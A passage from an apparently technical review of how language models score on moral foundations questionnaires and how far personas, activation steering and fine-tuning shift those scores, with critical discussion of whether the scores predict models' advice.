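All of these personas favour merit over equal incomes more strongly than people do. Even the post-materialist personas have a wider gap between merit and equality scores than any of Atari and colleagues' 19 countries, where the largest was 1.24 points. Only 4% of the post-materialist personas averaged 4 or more on equality, which is fewer than the average model's MFQ-1 fairness score of 4.41 out of 5 might suggest. Costa and colleagues didn't test gpt-oss-20B, and a set of personas that includes every combination of traits doesn't represent any real population. Still, the contrast suggests that a model with a liberal MFQ-1 profile may not start out egalitarian on the MFQ-2.

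The binding scores followed other traits. Loyalty rose from 2.77 among personas who were not at all proud of their country to 4.61 among the very proud. Purity rose from 2.55 among personas who considered religion not at all important to 4.09 among those who considered it quite important. When Greco and colleagues repeated the analysis with Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, national pride again best predicted loyalty, religiosity predicted purity, and materialism predicted equality and proportionality.

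These results are less impressive than they look. Half of the loyalty items are about loyalty to one's country, so describing a persona as very proud of its country nearly gives the model the answers to those items. The model also answered all 36 items in a single reply, which makes consistency easier. Greco and colleagues compared the scores with ratings by Google's Gemini 3 Pro of how each trait relates to each foundation, so the study doesn't show whether a proud or religious person would have answered the same way.

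The Spanish study *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) worked in the opposite direction, defining personas by their MFQ-2 foundations and having a model place them on a left-right scale. The model placed personas with more care and equality further left, and those with more proportionality, authority and loyalty further right, while purity mattered little. Atari and colleagues found the same directions in people. A model can evidently infer politics from a moral profile, but that doesn't show that it would produce the right profile when told only that it is a conservative.

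None of these studies gives a model a liberal or conservative persona and then scores it on equality and proportionality, so the revised conservative target is still largely untested. A proper test would need separate traditionalist and free-market personas, as well as the missing MFQ-2 averages for human conservatives.

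## How do models score when steered toward particular foundations?

A prompt can shift a model strongly toward the individualizing or the binding foundations as a group, but shifting one foundation without changing the others is much harder. When Andersen and Dichas steered one model's activations toward loyalty, the other four MFQ-1 scores all changed more than the loyalty score did.

### Early prompts and a donation task

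*Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* describes an early attempt to raise a model's score on one foundation at a time. The researchers tried various short prompts on OpenAI's GPT-3 DaVinci2 (2022). For each foundation, they kept the prompt that most raised that foundation's MFQ-1 score relative to the other four.

The researchers then used the same prompts in a conversation where the model was asked to donate to the charity Save the Children. If it agreed, it chose one of five amounts from $10 to $250. They ran this task 20 times per prompt.

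| Foundation | Prompt that raised it most | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | "You do not like to cause harm." | $88 |
| Fairness | "You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity." | $108 |
| Loyalty | "You would sacrifice yourself for your country." | $145 |
| Authority | "You believe in traditional roles." | $98 |
| Purity | "You believe that some people are more important than others." | $112 |
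| None | (no prompt) | $93 |

The model donated 39% less with the care prompt than with the loyalty prompt. Most of that gap arose because the loyalty prompt raised donations, while the care prompt left them close to what the model gave with no prompt.

The wording of the prompts may explain this result better than the foundations do. A sentence about sacrificing yourself could encourage giving even if it doesn't change the loyalty score, while a dislike of causing harm is no particular reason to donate. Telling the model that it was politically conservative lowered the average donation to $24, although conservatives tend to score higher than liberals on loyalty. The experiment shows that a moral prompt can change a choice outside the questionnaire, but it doesn't show that the foundation score caused the change.

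The purity prompt is odd too, since it mentions neither the body nor anything sacred and sounds more like a belief in hierarchy. A prompt picked for its effect on a score may raise that score for the wrong reason. The researchers found no prompt that raised the fairness score without raising the care score.

### Personas for a group of foundations

Andersen and Dichas wrote personas for the two groups of foundations and tested them on the six models that took the Norwegian MFQ-1. The attention check required a rating of 3 or lower for being good at math and 4 or higher for doing good, on a scale of 1 to 6. Because 92.2% of the 1,282 Norwegian respondents met both conditions, the researchers required each model to meet them with at least 92.2% probability.

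Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B passed. Qwen2.5-1.5B and two Norwegian models, NorMistral-7B and NorMistral-11B, failed. Any threshold between 37% and 94% would have given the same result, because no model had a probability in that range.

To measure how far the personas moved a model, Andersen and Dichas calculated

contrast = (B_b − B_i) + (I_i − I_b),

where B is the average of the three binding scores, I is the average of the two individualizing scores, and the subscript shows whether the model had the binding (b) or the individualizing (i) persona. Each score runs from 6 to 36, so the largest possible contrast is 60. The contrasts were 32.6 for Gemma 4, 21.9 for Qwen3-14B and 20.0 for Qwen3-8B. On the 0–5 scale, the average shift per group of foundations was about 2.7 points for Gemma 4 and 1.7 to 1.8 for the Qwen models, which is larger than any gap between American liberals and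 conservatives on the MFQ-1.

NorMistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B hardly responded to steering, with contrasts of 1.8 and 0.4. Andersen and Dichas conclude that prompts can't steer the models that fail the check, but NorMistral-11B also failed it and had a contrast of about 11.5.

The contrast compares the two personas with each other and not with the unsteered model, so a high value doesn't show that the binding persona raised the binding scores. It also doesn't show whether loyalty, authority and purity moved together. Each persona also includes a ranking. The individualizing one always puts the individual before rules and group interests, and the binding one puts the community before individual wishes. Some of the contrast may simply come from the models following these rankings.

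### A persona for the average Norwegian

The table shows how giving each model the persona of an adult Norwegian changed its squared Mahalanobis distance (d²) from the average Norwegian profile. The last column gives the percentage change in the unsquared distance (d), because a percentage cut in d² overstates how much closer the model has come.

| Model | d² without persona | d² with persona | Cut in d² | Cut in distance |
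|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3.65 | 2.05 | 44% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.26 | 2.37 | 62% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.59 | 2.69 | 77% | 52% |

The average Norwegian respondent has a d² of about 5, so before steering, Gemma 4 was closer to the national average than many Norwegians are.

The order of the answer options mattered about as much as the persona. When Andersen and Dichas reversed the numbering so that 1 meant the strongest endorsement, Gemma 4's unsteered d² fell from 5.42 to 2.80 and Qwen3-14B's from 8.98 to 4.42. They couldn't tell which order gave the truer profile, so they averaged the scores from both. The persona still brought the two models closer. Qwen3-8B's figures come from the usual order only, because reversing the scale cut its chance of passing the attention check without a persona from 99% to 30%.

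With the persona, Qwen3-8B passed the reversed check 98% of the time. The persona apparently changed whether the model responded to the answer labels, not just which answers it chose. A researcher who looked only at the scores could easily mistake this effect for a change in moral outlook.

The persona describes the model as having a "moderate" moral outlook typical of Norwegians. Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B initially scored well above the Norwegians on care and fairness, so the word "moderate" alone may have helped by lowering those scores toward the middle. Andersen and Dichas wrote a plainer Norwegian persona without that phrase but report no distances for it.

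### Steering with a single pair of sentences

For activation steering, Andersen and Dichas built each vector from two sentences. In the loyalty pair, one speaker is deeply loyal to family, group and country, and the other betrays all three without hesitation. They ran both sentences through the model, averaged the activations at layer 15 over each sentence, and subtracted the second average from the first. They added five times this difference to the activations at the same layer while the model answered the questionnaire, or subtracted it to push toward betrayal.

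The table gives Gemma 4's scores, converted to the 0–5 scale. They come from the usual answer order only.

| Condition | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.78 | 4.78 | 3.03 | 2.68 | 3.12 | 5.42 |
| Toward loyalty | 3.50 | 3.48 | 3.98 | 4.07 | 4.10 | 5.67 |
| Toward betrayal | 3.98 | 3.95 | 3.20 | 3.23 | 3.38 | 1.87 |
| Toward individualizing | 3.77 | 4.48 | 4.12 | 4.08 | 4.27 | 8.34 |
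| Toward binding | 1.85 | 2.82 | 2.68 | 2.58 | 2.87 | 8.65 |
| Norwegian average | 3.45 | 3.50 | 2.60 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 0 |

Steering toward loyalty raised the loyalty score by 0.95 points, but it also raised authority by 1.4 and purity by 1.0, and lowered care and fairness by 1.3 each. Together, these four side effects amount to a straight-line distance of 2.5 points, more than twice the intended change.

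The other pushes had stranger effects. The push toward betrayal raised loyalty slightly and left Gemma 4's scores closer to the average Norwegian's than any other push did. The individualizing vector lowered care and fairness and raised the three binding foundations by more than a point each. The binding vector lowered all five foundations.

The binding push lowered loyalty, authority and purity, yet the summary score, binding minus individualizing, rose from −1.84 to +0.38. The first figure matches the liberals on YourMorals.org, and the second is above the conservatives' +0.12. A researcher who reported only this score could claim to have turned a liberal profile into a conservative one.

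The contrast formula used for the personas gives a more sensible result for the individualizing and binding vectors. For Gemma 4, their contrast is about 2, compared with 32.6 for the personas.

In the two Qwen3 models, steering with the loyalty vector brought all five foundation scores within 0.13 points of each other on the 6–36 scale. The individualizing and binding vectors lowered Qwen3-14B's scores to about 8.8 and 7.0, close to the minimum of 6. When a model answers every item the same way, its scores no longer show a distinct moral profile, even if one of the five matches the target.

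### Steering with hundreds of scenarios

Yu and colleagues had much more success with a more elaborate method. The first version of their paper covers two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and a later version covers 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios added to the Moral Foundations Vignettes. Human experts reviewed them, and 39 raters judged them about as wrong as the originals (3.31 against 3.45 on a 5-point scale). The study also has a control set of social norm scenarios, which describe acts that break a convention but aren't immoral.

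Yu and colleagues built a separate vector for each foundation at each layer from the activations at the last token of each scenario. They used the social norm scenarios as the contrast and scaled every vector to length 1.

The strength of the push needs some care, because activations are much larger in some models and layers than in others. Yu and colleagues therefore defined it relative to the activations already there,

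ρ = α / r,

where α is the length of the added vector and r is the average length of the activations at that layer, measured on 10,000 web documents. They tried values of ρ from −0.2 to 0.2. To check that the model still worked, they gave 11 of the 14 models a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and none lost more than 2.25 percentage points in this range.

They chose the layer by trying all of them. At each layer, they fitted a straight line to the change in the questionnaire score,

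ΔS = kα,

and picked the layer with the largest slope k, provided that the slope was positive and the line fitted well (R² of at least 0.9, p of at most 0.05). They found such a layer for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. Both exceptions were in the instruction-tuned Qwen3 30B. That model scored only 26% on the knowledge test, where guessing would give 25%, so reading its answers from the probabilities of the options may not have worked at all.

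These slopes somewhat overstate the effect of steering. Yu and colleagues chose the best of dozens of layers using the same MFQ-2 items they used to measure the effect, and even a mediocre vector will score higher at some layers by chance. They could have chosen the layer with half the items and measured the effect with the other half.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the slope was 0.239 for care, 0.191 for fairness and 0.187 for purity, but only 0.081 for loyalty and 0.041 for authority. The same increase in steering strength therefore changed the care score almost six times as much as the authority score. Yu and colleagues suspect that this comes from training the model as an assistant, which rewards it for following instructions and being helpful. If the model treats these as ordinary social norms, subtracting the social norm scenarios would remove much of the effect of the authority and loyalty vectors.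 This explanation is plausible, but the slopes alone don't rule out simpler ones, such as vignettes that capture authority less well than they capture care.

Yu and colleagues also tried a finer tool, the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of 64 "features" drawn from about 131,000. Many features respond to a recognizable topic, such as descriptions of extreme suffering. For each foundation, they steered with the ten features whose directions were most similar to that foundation's original, "dense" vector.

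In the first version of the paper, this raised Llama's slopes to 0.523 for care, 0.301 for loyalty and 0.234 for authority. In the later version, the sparse method had a larger slope than the dense one in 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation. At the strongest setting, it also lowered Llama's score on the knowledge test by about 3.4 points, compared with 0.6 for the dense vector.

It is less clear whether the features represent the foundations. Among the Llama features labelled "authority", one responds to polite, expert-style explanations and another to job titles containing the word "assistant". Expertise and job titles relate to authority, but a person can value both without believing in obedience.

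### How far does pushing one foundation move the others?

Yu and colleagues report how each vector changed its own foundation's score but not how it changed the other four. A loyalty vector that raised every score on the MFQ-2 would look as successful in their results as one that raised only loyalty. This is a real possibility because the MFQ-2 has no reverse-worded items to reveal a general shift toward higher ratings.

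How the models represent the foundations offers some indirect evidence. For each pair of foundations, Yu and colleagues built a vector from the difference between the two foundations' scenarios, then tested how well it separated Reddit posts that people had labelled with one foundation or the other. For loyalty and authority, the separation was between 0.06 and 0.27 standard deviations in all 14 models, so the vectors barely separated the two. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.07 for that pair but 0.82 for purity and authority.

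Purity was distinct from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care, also in 12 of 14. If steering follows this pattern, a loyalty vector will usually raise authority as well, and a fairness vector may affect authority more than care. Raising authority along with loyalty could be acceptable if the target is a conservative profile with all the binding foundations raised, but not if the aim is to raise loyalty alone.

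The pattern doesn't match Gemma 4's scores very well, because the loyalty vector raised purity as much as loyalty in that model. It could also arise because a vector built from tidy one-sentence scenarios fails to separate messy Reddit posts, even if the model represents loyalty and authority quite differently. Steering with each vector in turn and publishing all the scores would test this without new data.

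### Why did one method work better?

The number of examples is probably part of the answer. Suppose each entry of a sentence's activation is a moral component plus unrelated detail with standard deviation s. The difference between two averages of n sentences each then contains unrelated detail of about

s√(2/n),

which is 1.4s for one pair and 0.1s for 200 sentences on each side. The pairs that Andersen and Dichas wrote also differ in more than their foundation. One speaker in each pair is admirable and the other is callous or treacherous, so the vector may partly encode good against bad. Both sides of Yu and colleagues' comparison describe someone breaking a rule.

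Steering strength may matter just as much. Andersen and Dichas added five times the raw difference at every token, without reporting its size relative to the activations. Yu and colleagues added a vector at most a fifth as long as the usual activation, and only at the last token. Andersen and Dichas chose their multiplier by testing NorMistral-7B, one of the models that failed the attention check, and found that larger multipliers flattened its answers further. A multiplier of five may already have been too large for the Qwen3 models, which would explain why their profiles collapsed.

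Andersen and Dichas also used layer 15 in every model, although it is about a third of the way through some and halfway through others, while Yu and colleagues searched for a layer that worked. Some of the gap between the two results therefore comes from how each team chose its layers. At layer 15, Gemma 4's loyalty vector would have failed Yu and colleagues' filter, since a straight line through its three loyalty scores has an R² of only about 0.6. Another layer might have done better.

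Andersen and Dichas used the MFQ-1 in Norwegian, while Yu and colleagues used the MFQ-2 in English. They also tested different models, so we can't tell from these two studies which difference mattered most. Steering Gemma 4 with the 200-scenario vectors and giving it both versions of the questionnaire would separate the effects of some of these differences.

### Equality, proportionality and liberty

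None of these studies steered toward liberty. Yu and colleagues built vectors for only the five original foundations, although the Moral Foundations Vignettes also cover liberty.

They also used a single fairness vector for equality and proportionality, and scored it by averaging the items from both scales. A half-point rise in this average could mean that both scores rose by half a point, or that equality rose by a full point and proportionality stayed the same. In people, the first change would predict a small move to the left politically, and the second a larger one. The researchers could find out which change occurred by scoring the two scales separately, using the answers they already have.

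Researchers would need scenarios in which equality and proportionality conflict to get a separate vector for each. They could write pairs of scenarios about the same workers sharing the same bonus, split evenly in one and by hours worked in the other. The difference between the averages would give a direction from equality to proportionality, and researchers could then use the MFQ-2 to test whether steering along it raises the proportionality score and lowers the equality score. This direction would be more useful for a free-market conservative target than any of the five existing vectors.

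### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning could in principle target a whole profile, because training can reward a model for matching several scores at once, but the evidence here comes from fine-tuning for other purposes. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* compares DaVinci2 with DaVinci3, a later version that the researchers believed OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They report that DaVinci3's MFQ-1 profile was further from human profiles, and suggest that this training caused the difference.

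Their own figures are more mixed. They compared both models with liberals, moderates and conservatives from three samples, nine groups in all. DaVinci3 was closer than DaVinci2 to five groups, including all three South Korean ones, further from three, and equally far from one. The training may have moved the profile toward some people and away from others, but other differences between the models could also explain these results.

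Yu and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. After this training, the foundation vectors separated moral from non-moral posts better in the Llama and Mistral families, but usually about as well or worse in Qwen2.5. A vector that works in a base model may therefore need to be rebuilt after fine-tuning.

A researcher who fine-tunes a model toward a profile would also have to keep the test out of the training data. A model trained on conservatives' answers to the MFQ-1 could learn only those 30 ratings, so its MFQ-1 score would be the least informative. The MFQ-2 or the Moral Foundations Vignettes would be a better test, as long as the training examples didn't paraphrase their items.

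## Do a steered model's scores predict what it says and does elsewhere?

Suppose a researcher steers a chatbot until it strongly agrees that children should learn respect for authority and that soldiers should obey orders. A user then asks it whether to tell some colleagues about a big company event that her boss has deliberately hidden from them. The chatbot may still advise her to go against her boss, and the researcher could not predict this from its authority score.

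Researchers have hardly tested whether steering that raises a model's score also changes the advice it gives. The closest evidence comes from comparisons between unsteered models, where MFQ-1 scores predict advice poorly. Prompts that state moral values do change models' political answers, mostly in the directions human data suggest, but those answers also come from a questionnaire rather than from advice.

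### Scores and advice

Julia's dilemma is one of 227 that Jung, Lutz and colleagues used in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025). They gave the MFQ-1 and questionnaires on sexism and racism to 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They then looked for the same attitudes in ordinary tasks, asking the models to write reference letters for men and women (sexism), give advice on where to live (racism) and give advice on the dilemmas (morality).

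GPT-4o judged which side each piece of advice took. A model's advice score for a foundation is the share of that foundation's dilemmas in which the advice favoured it, so ambiguous advice lowers the score as much as opposing advice does. When two of the researchers labelled 100 answers, their labels matched GPT-4o's 88% of the time.

Jung and colleagues ranked 16 of the models by questionnaire score and by advice score, leaving out one that didn't follow the instructions. The correlation between the two rankings was negative or weakly positive for every foundation. The correlations for sexism and racism were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to show more bias in the letters and housing advice.

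The models' moral advice differed little, as the table shows. The last column is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, multiplied by the number of dilemmas.

| Foundation | Dilemmas | Lowest advice score | Highest advice score | Gap in dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 37 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 7 |
| Fairness | 43 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 5 |
| Loyalty | 43 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 6 |
| Authority | 60 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 7 |
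| Purity | 44 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 8 |

No model sided with authority in much more than a third of the authority dilemmas. With so little variation, it would be hard to predict which model gives more deferential advice, even with a good questionnaire. A steered model might move well outside these ranges, and the study can't show whether its score would then predict its advice better.

Some of the advice scores are also debatable. In one care dilemma, a dog has seriously injured a child, and the scoring treats putting the dog down as the caring choice. In one purity dilemma, a family friend refuses to shower, and advice to keep quiet out of tact counts against purity.

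Another limit is that with only 16 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be clearly different from zero, so a moderate link for some foundations remains possible. The study's more favourable result is uncertain for the same reason. Across 17 models, authority scores correlated at 0.43 with benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection, and fairness scores correlated at −0.37 with hostile sexism. Jung and colleagues count this in the questionnaires' favour because human studies find the same directions, but neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

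The questionnaire scores are themselves unstable, which is part of the problem. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, only 40% of Llama 3.1 8B's MFQ-1 answers stayed the same. For Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent model, only 72% did. Jung and colleagues also suggest that blunt questions about sensitive topics trigger safety-trained responses that a request for a reference letter doesn't.

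### Abstract values and concrete cases

In an earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) gave two moral questionnaires, the MFQ-1 and the Moral Foundations Vignettes, to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Each model was reasonably consistent within each questionnaire, compared with people. But the values it endorsed on the MFQ-1 contradicted its judgments of the specific wrongs in the vignettes.

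Nunes and colleagues call this hypocrisy, which suggests that the model has values and fails to live up to them. A simpler explanation is that the two sets of answers come from different sources. A model can learn from one kind of text how people talk about loyalty in general, and from another how they react to an employee who mocks his company.

Both models are now old, but newer ones seem to have a similar problem, since Costa and colleagues' MFQ-1 scores don't match Kirgis's vignette ratings on loyalty. The two studies used different models and human samples, so the comparison is rough. Still, a researcher could conclude from one instrument that a model needs more emphasis on loyalty to match Americans, and from the other that it needs almost no increase.

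A model's answers can also depend on who seems to be asking. Yu and colleagues cite work by Simmons on "moral mimicry", in which models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person writing the prompt. So a score from a prompt that mentions no user may not hold when the user sounds like a progressive activist.

### Does the score measure anything in a model?

Researchers can average six answers even if the answers have nothing in common. In people, the average is meaningful because those who agree with one loyalty item tend to agree with the others. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) argue in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* that researchers can't assume the same of models.

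They tested this with two personality questionnaires, not the MFQ. One covers six broad traits, such as honesty and extraversion, and the other covers "dark" traits like sadism and entitlement. They collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo) at varying temperatures and compared them with answers from 365 people in the UK.

People's answers to the first questionnaire mostly grouped by trait, but the models' answers did not. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-worded items, whatever trait they were meant to measure. GPT-4 Turbo answered some items the same way every time, which made factor analysis impossible.

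Average scores would have hidden the problem. Among people, honesty correlated negatively with all four dark traits, with correlations from −0.33 to −0.57. GPT-4's correlations ranged from −0.22 to −0.24, which looks like a weaker version of the human pattern. A researcher who checked only these figures might have concluded that the questionnaires were valid for GPT-4.

The argument has a weakness, which Peereboom and colleagues partly acknowledge. Factor analysis needs differences between individuals, but 400 runs of one model may be more like asking one person 400 times. Suppose the model's answer to item i on a given run is

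answer_i = c_i + noise_i,

where c_i is its stable position on that item. A constant doesn't contribute to a correlation, so the correlations between items across runs reflect only the noise. A model with perfectly stable positions could therefore fail this test. Using different personas as the "individuals" would create real variation, but Jung and colleagues point out that the results may then depend on which personas the researcher chose.

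The study is therefore good evidence that we shouldn't assume a model's score means what the same score would mean for a person, but weaker evidence that models have no stable positions. According to Yu and colleagues' review of earlier work, other researchers have found that a simple classifier can distinguish the moral foundations using the activations in a model's middle layers. The distinctions may thus exist inside the model even if the questionnaire measures them badly. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, similarly cautions that results on moral tests don't necessarily imply stable moral beliefs.

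### From moral values to political positions

If moral scores mean something in a model, changing its stated moral values should change its other answers in predictable ways. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, tested this on 12 models, from Llama 2 7B (2023) to GPT-5.2 (2025). They told a model that it had either agreed or disagreed with all six MFQ-1 items for one foundation. They then gave it the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 propositions to score a respondent from −10 to 10 on two axes, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian).

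The table shows the average position after agreement minus the average position after disagreement. Positive numbers mean further right or more authoritarian. In the last column, the model acted as a political strategist and picked the answers most likely to appeal to a voter with those moral views.

| Foundation | Economic shift | Social shift | Social shift, strategist prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
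| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 | −5.31 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 | −5.57 |
| Loyalty | +1.81 | +5.36 | +8.34 |
| Authority | +2.90 | +6.80 | +9.28 |
| Purity | +0.61 | +4.83 | +7.09 |

Steering on each of the five foundations moved the models, on average, in the direction that human data predict, and authority had the most consistent effect. The pattern also resembles the one Kivikangas describes outside the United States, where care and fairness are associated with economic positions and the binding foundations with social ones.

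Steering toward purity had little effect on the economic axis. At most seven of the 12 models moved right, and the average shift was only 0.03 when the prompt described another person's values instead of the model's own. This isn't necessarily a failure, since in Atari and colleagues' mostly American data, people with higher purity scores supported redistribution slightly more when the other foundations were held constant. The large shifts on the social axis for care and fairness fit human data less well, since conservatism had practically no relationship with either foundation in the Finnish sample.

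These shifts compare complete agreement with complete disagreement, and hardly anyone rejects every care item, so their sizes aren't a guide to what ordinary steering would do. Yuan and colleagues also didn't measure the corresponding shifts in people for any of the five foundations, only for two ethical theories, utilitarianism and deontology, with 30 people in each group. People who mostly accepted utilitarian choices were 0.77 points further right economically than people who mostly rejected them, while the models shifted by 2.35. The strategist prompt made most of the shifts even larger, which fits the earlier evidence that models exaggerate political differences.

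Some of the effect probably comes from overlap between the two tests. For example, the Political Compass includes the proposition that the most important thing for children to learn is to accept discipline, which is close to the MFQ-1 item about teaching children to respect authority. A model whose prompt states that it agrees with one will probably agree with the other. Activation steering adds no such statement to the prompt, so a vector that raises the authority score might not produce the same political shift.

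### Foundation scores as the input

*Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual order by starting with scores and building personas from them. The researchers collected interviews, annual reports and news articles for 25 chief executives of drug and biotechnology companies, and used a text-analysis tool to score each executive's material on the five foundations. They then put each executive's scores into a prompt, along with details such as age and education, and had an OpenAI model answer the MFQ-1 as that executive.

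The answers correlated with the scores in the prompt at 0.60 for care, 0.64 for fairness, 0.63 for loyalty and 0.67 for purity, but only 0.18 for authority. With 25 executives, the true correlation for authority could lie between about −0.23 and 0.54, so authority may not be a real exception. Personas built from the texts alone matched the scores poorly. Nobody asked the executives themselves to fill out the questionnaire. The correlations are useful evidence that a model can turn numbers into a moral profile, but comparing its answers with scores it was given mostly tests whether it follows instructions.

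Garzon-Vico and colleagues then built 181 of these personas and gave them a different task, judging whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several others. In an earlier study of 307 people, those with higher care and purity scores found this less acceptable. The researchers ran two prompts five times each, one telling the model to rely on a single foundation at a time and the other letting it use all five.

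The results changed with the prompt. Higher authority scores went with more acceptance of the killing in all five runs of the first prompt, but with less acceptance in four of the five runs of the second. Nor did the MFQ-1 scores predict much. If five scores have no relationship with the judgments of n personas, a regression will still appear to explain an average share of

R² = 5 / (n − 1) = 5/180 ≈ 0.028

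of the variation by chance. The real figures were between 0.017 and 0.051 for the first prompt and between 0.003 and 0.015 for the second.

The personas reproduced much of their assigned profile on the MFQ-1, but their scores predicted almost nothing about how they would judge the dilemmas. Garzon-Vico and colleagues still conclude that the personas approximate human moral judgment, partly because most of the correlations didn't differ significantly from the human ones. But failing to find a difference isn't evidence of a match, especially when the effects are this small.

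### What a political persona changes inside a model

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, found that a persona changes a model's internal workings as well as the words it picks at the end. They told eight models to respond as "an American liberal Democrat" or "an American conservative Republican", and recorded the activations for thousands of common words before each model began its reply.

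In Llama 3.1 8B without a persona, a word's association with "liberal" or "conservative" was almost unrelated to its association with "good" or "bad" (a correlation of 0.02). With the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (0.75), as were words closer to "conservative" with the conservative persona (0.79). The differences between the two personas were very similar across the eight models.

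The personas also changed how the model represented moral claims. Kozlowski and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on uncontroversial examples, without a persona, to recognize acceptable actions from the model's activations. They then applied the classifiers to disputed actions that conservatives usually defend, on topics such as abortion and gun ownership. The median probability of "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% with the liberal persona and between 67% and 97% with the conservative one.

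This doesn't show that the model has adopted conservative values, because the classifiers may be detecting its prediction of what a conservative would say. To make that prediction, a model has to represent what conservatives consider good. The biggest internal change also concerned the political labels themselves, followed by contrasts such as collective against individual and soft against hard. The main results include no foundation scores, so they don't show whether a persona that changes the representations more also comes closer to real conservatives on the MFQ.

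When Kozlowski and colleagues pushed the model's activations along one contrast, such as soft against hard, its ratings on other contrasts changed too. These side effects depended on the persona. The conservative persona's own relations between contrasts predicted its side effects better (0.74) than the liberal persona's relations did (0.57). A loyalty vector could therefore raise authority scores more under one persona than another, so a researcher who combines a persona with a steering vector would have to test the two together.

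### The case for using the questionnaire anyway

The best argument for the questionnaire is that steering compares a model with itself. Jung and colleagues compared different models, which may use the answer scale differently and have different habits when giving advice. Suppose model m's advice score A depends on its questionnaire score S as

A_m = a_m + bS_m,

where a_m is the model's own starting point. If one model scores 2 on authority and has an advice score of 0.34, while another scores 3 and has 0.25, the questionnaire ranks them in the wrong order. But b could still be positive, so that raising either model's authority score would also make its advice more deferential. When a researcher steers one model, a_m stays the same and cancels out.

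This is a reasonable defence, but it assumes that steering changes the advice and the questionnaire answers through the same mechanism. A vector could instead make the model more likely to pick high numbers, which would raise S without changing A. The donation experiment in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* comes closest to testing this. Its prompts changed the amounts donated, but it did not show that the foundation scores were responsible.

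The questionnaire is more convincing as a way to catch failures than as a predictor of what a model says and does elsewhere. It is quick to run, its scores can be compared with human averages, and it showed that some models failed the attention check and that the loyalty vector changed every other foundation more than loyalty. If steering doesn't change a model's authority score at all, the researcher has good reason to doubt that it worked, although the model's advice might still have changed.

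A direct test would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could steer one model toward authority at several strengths, each time recording its MFQ-2 authority score and its advice on Julia's dilemma and the 59 others about authority. Repeating this with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the change comes simply from disturbing the model. If the advice became more deferential as the score rose, and the random vectors had no such effect, the score would be a useful guide to the advice for that model and steering method.
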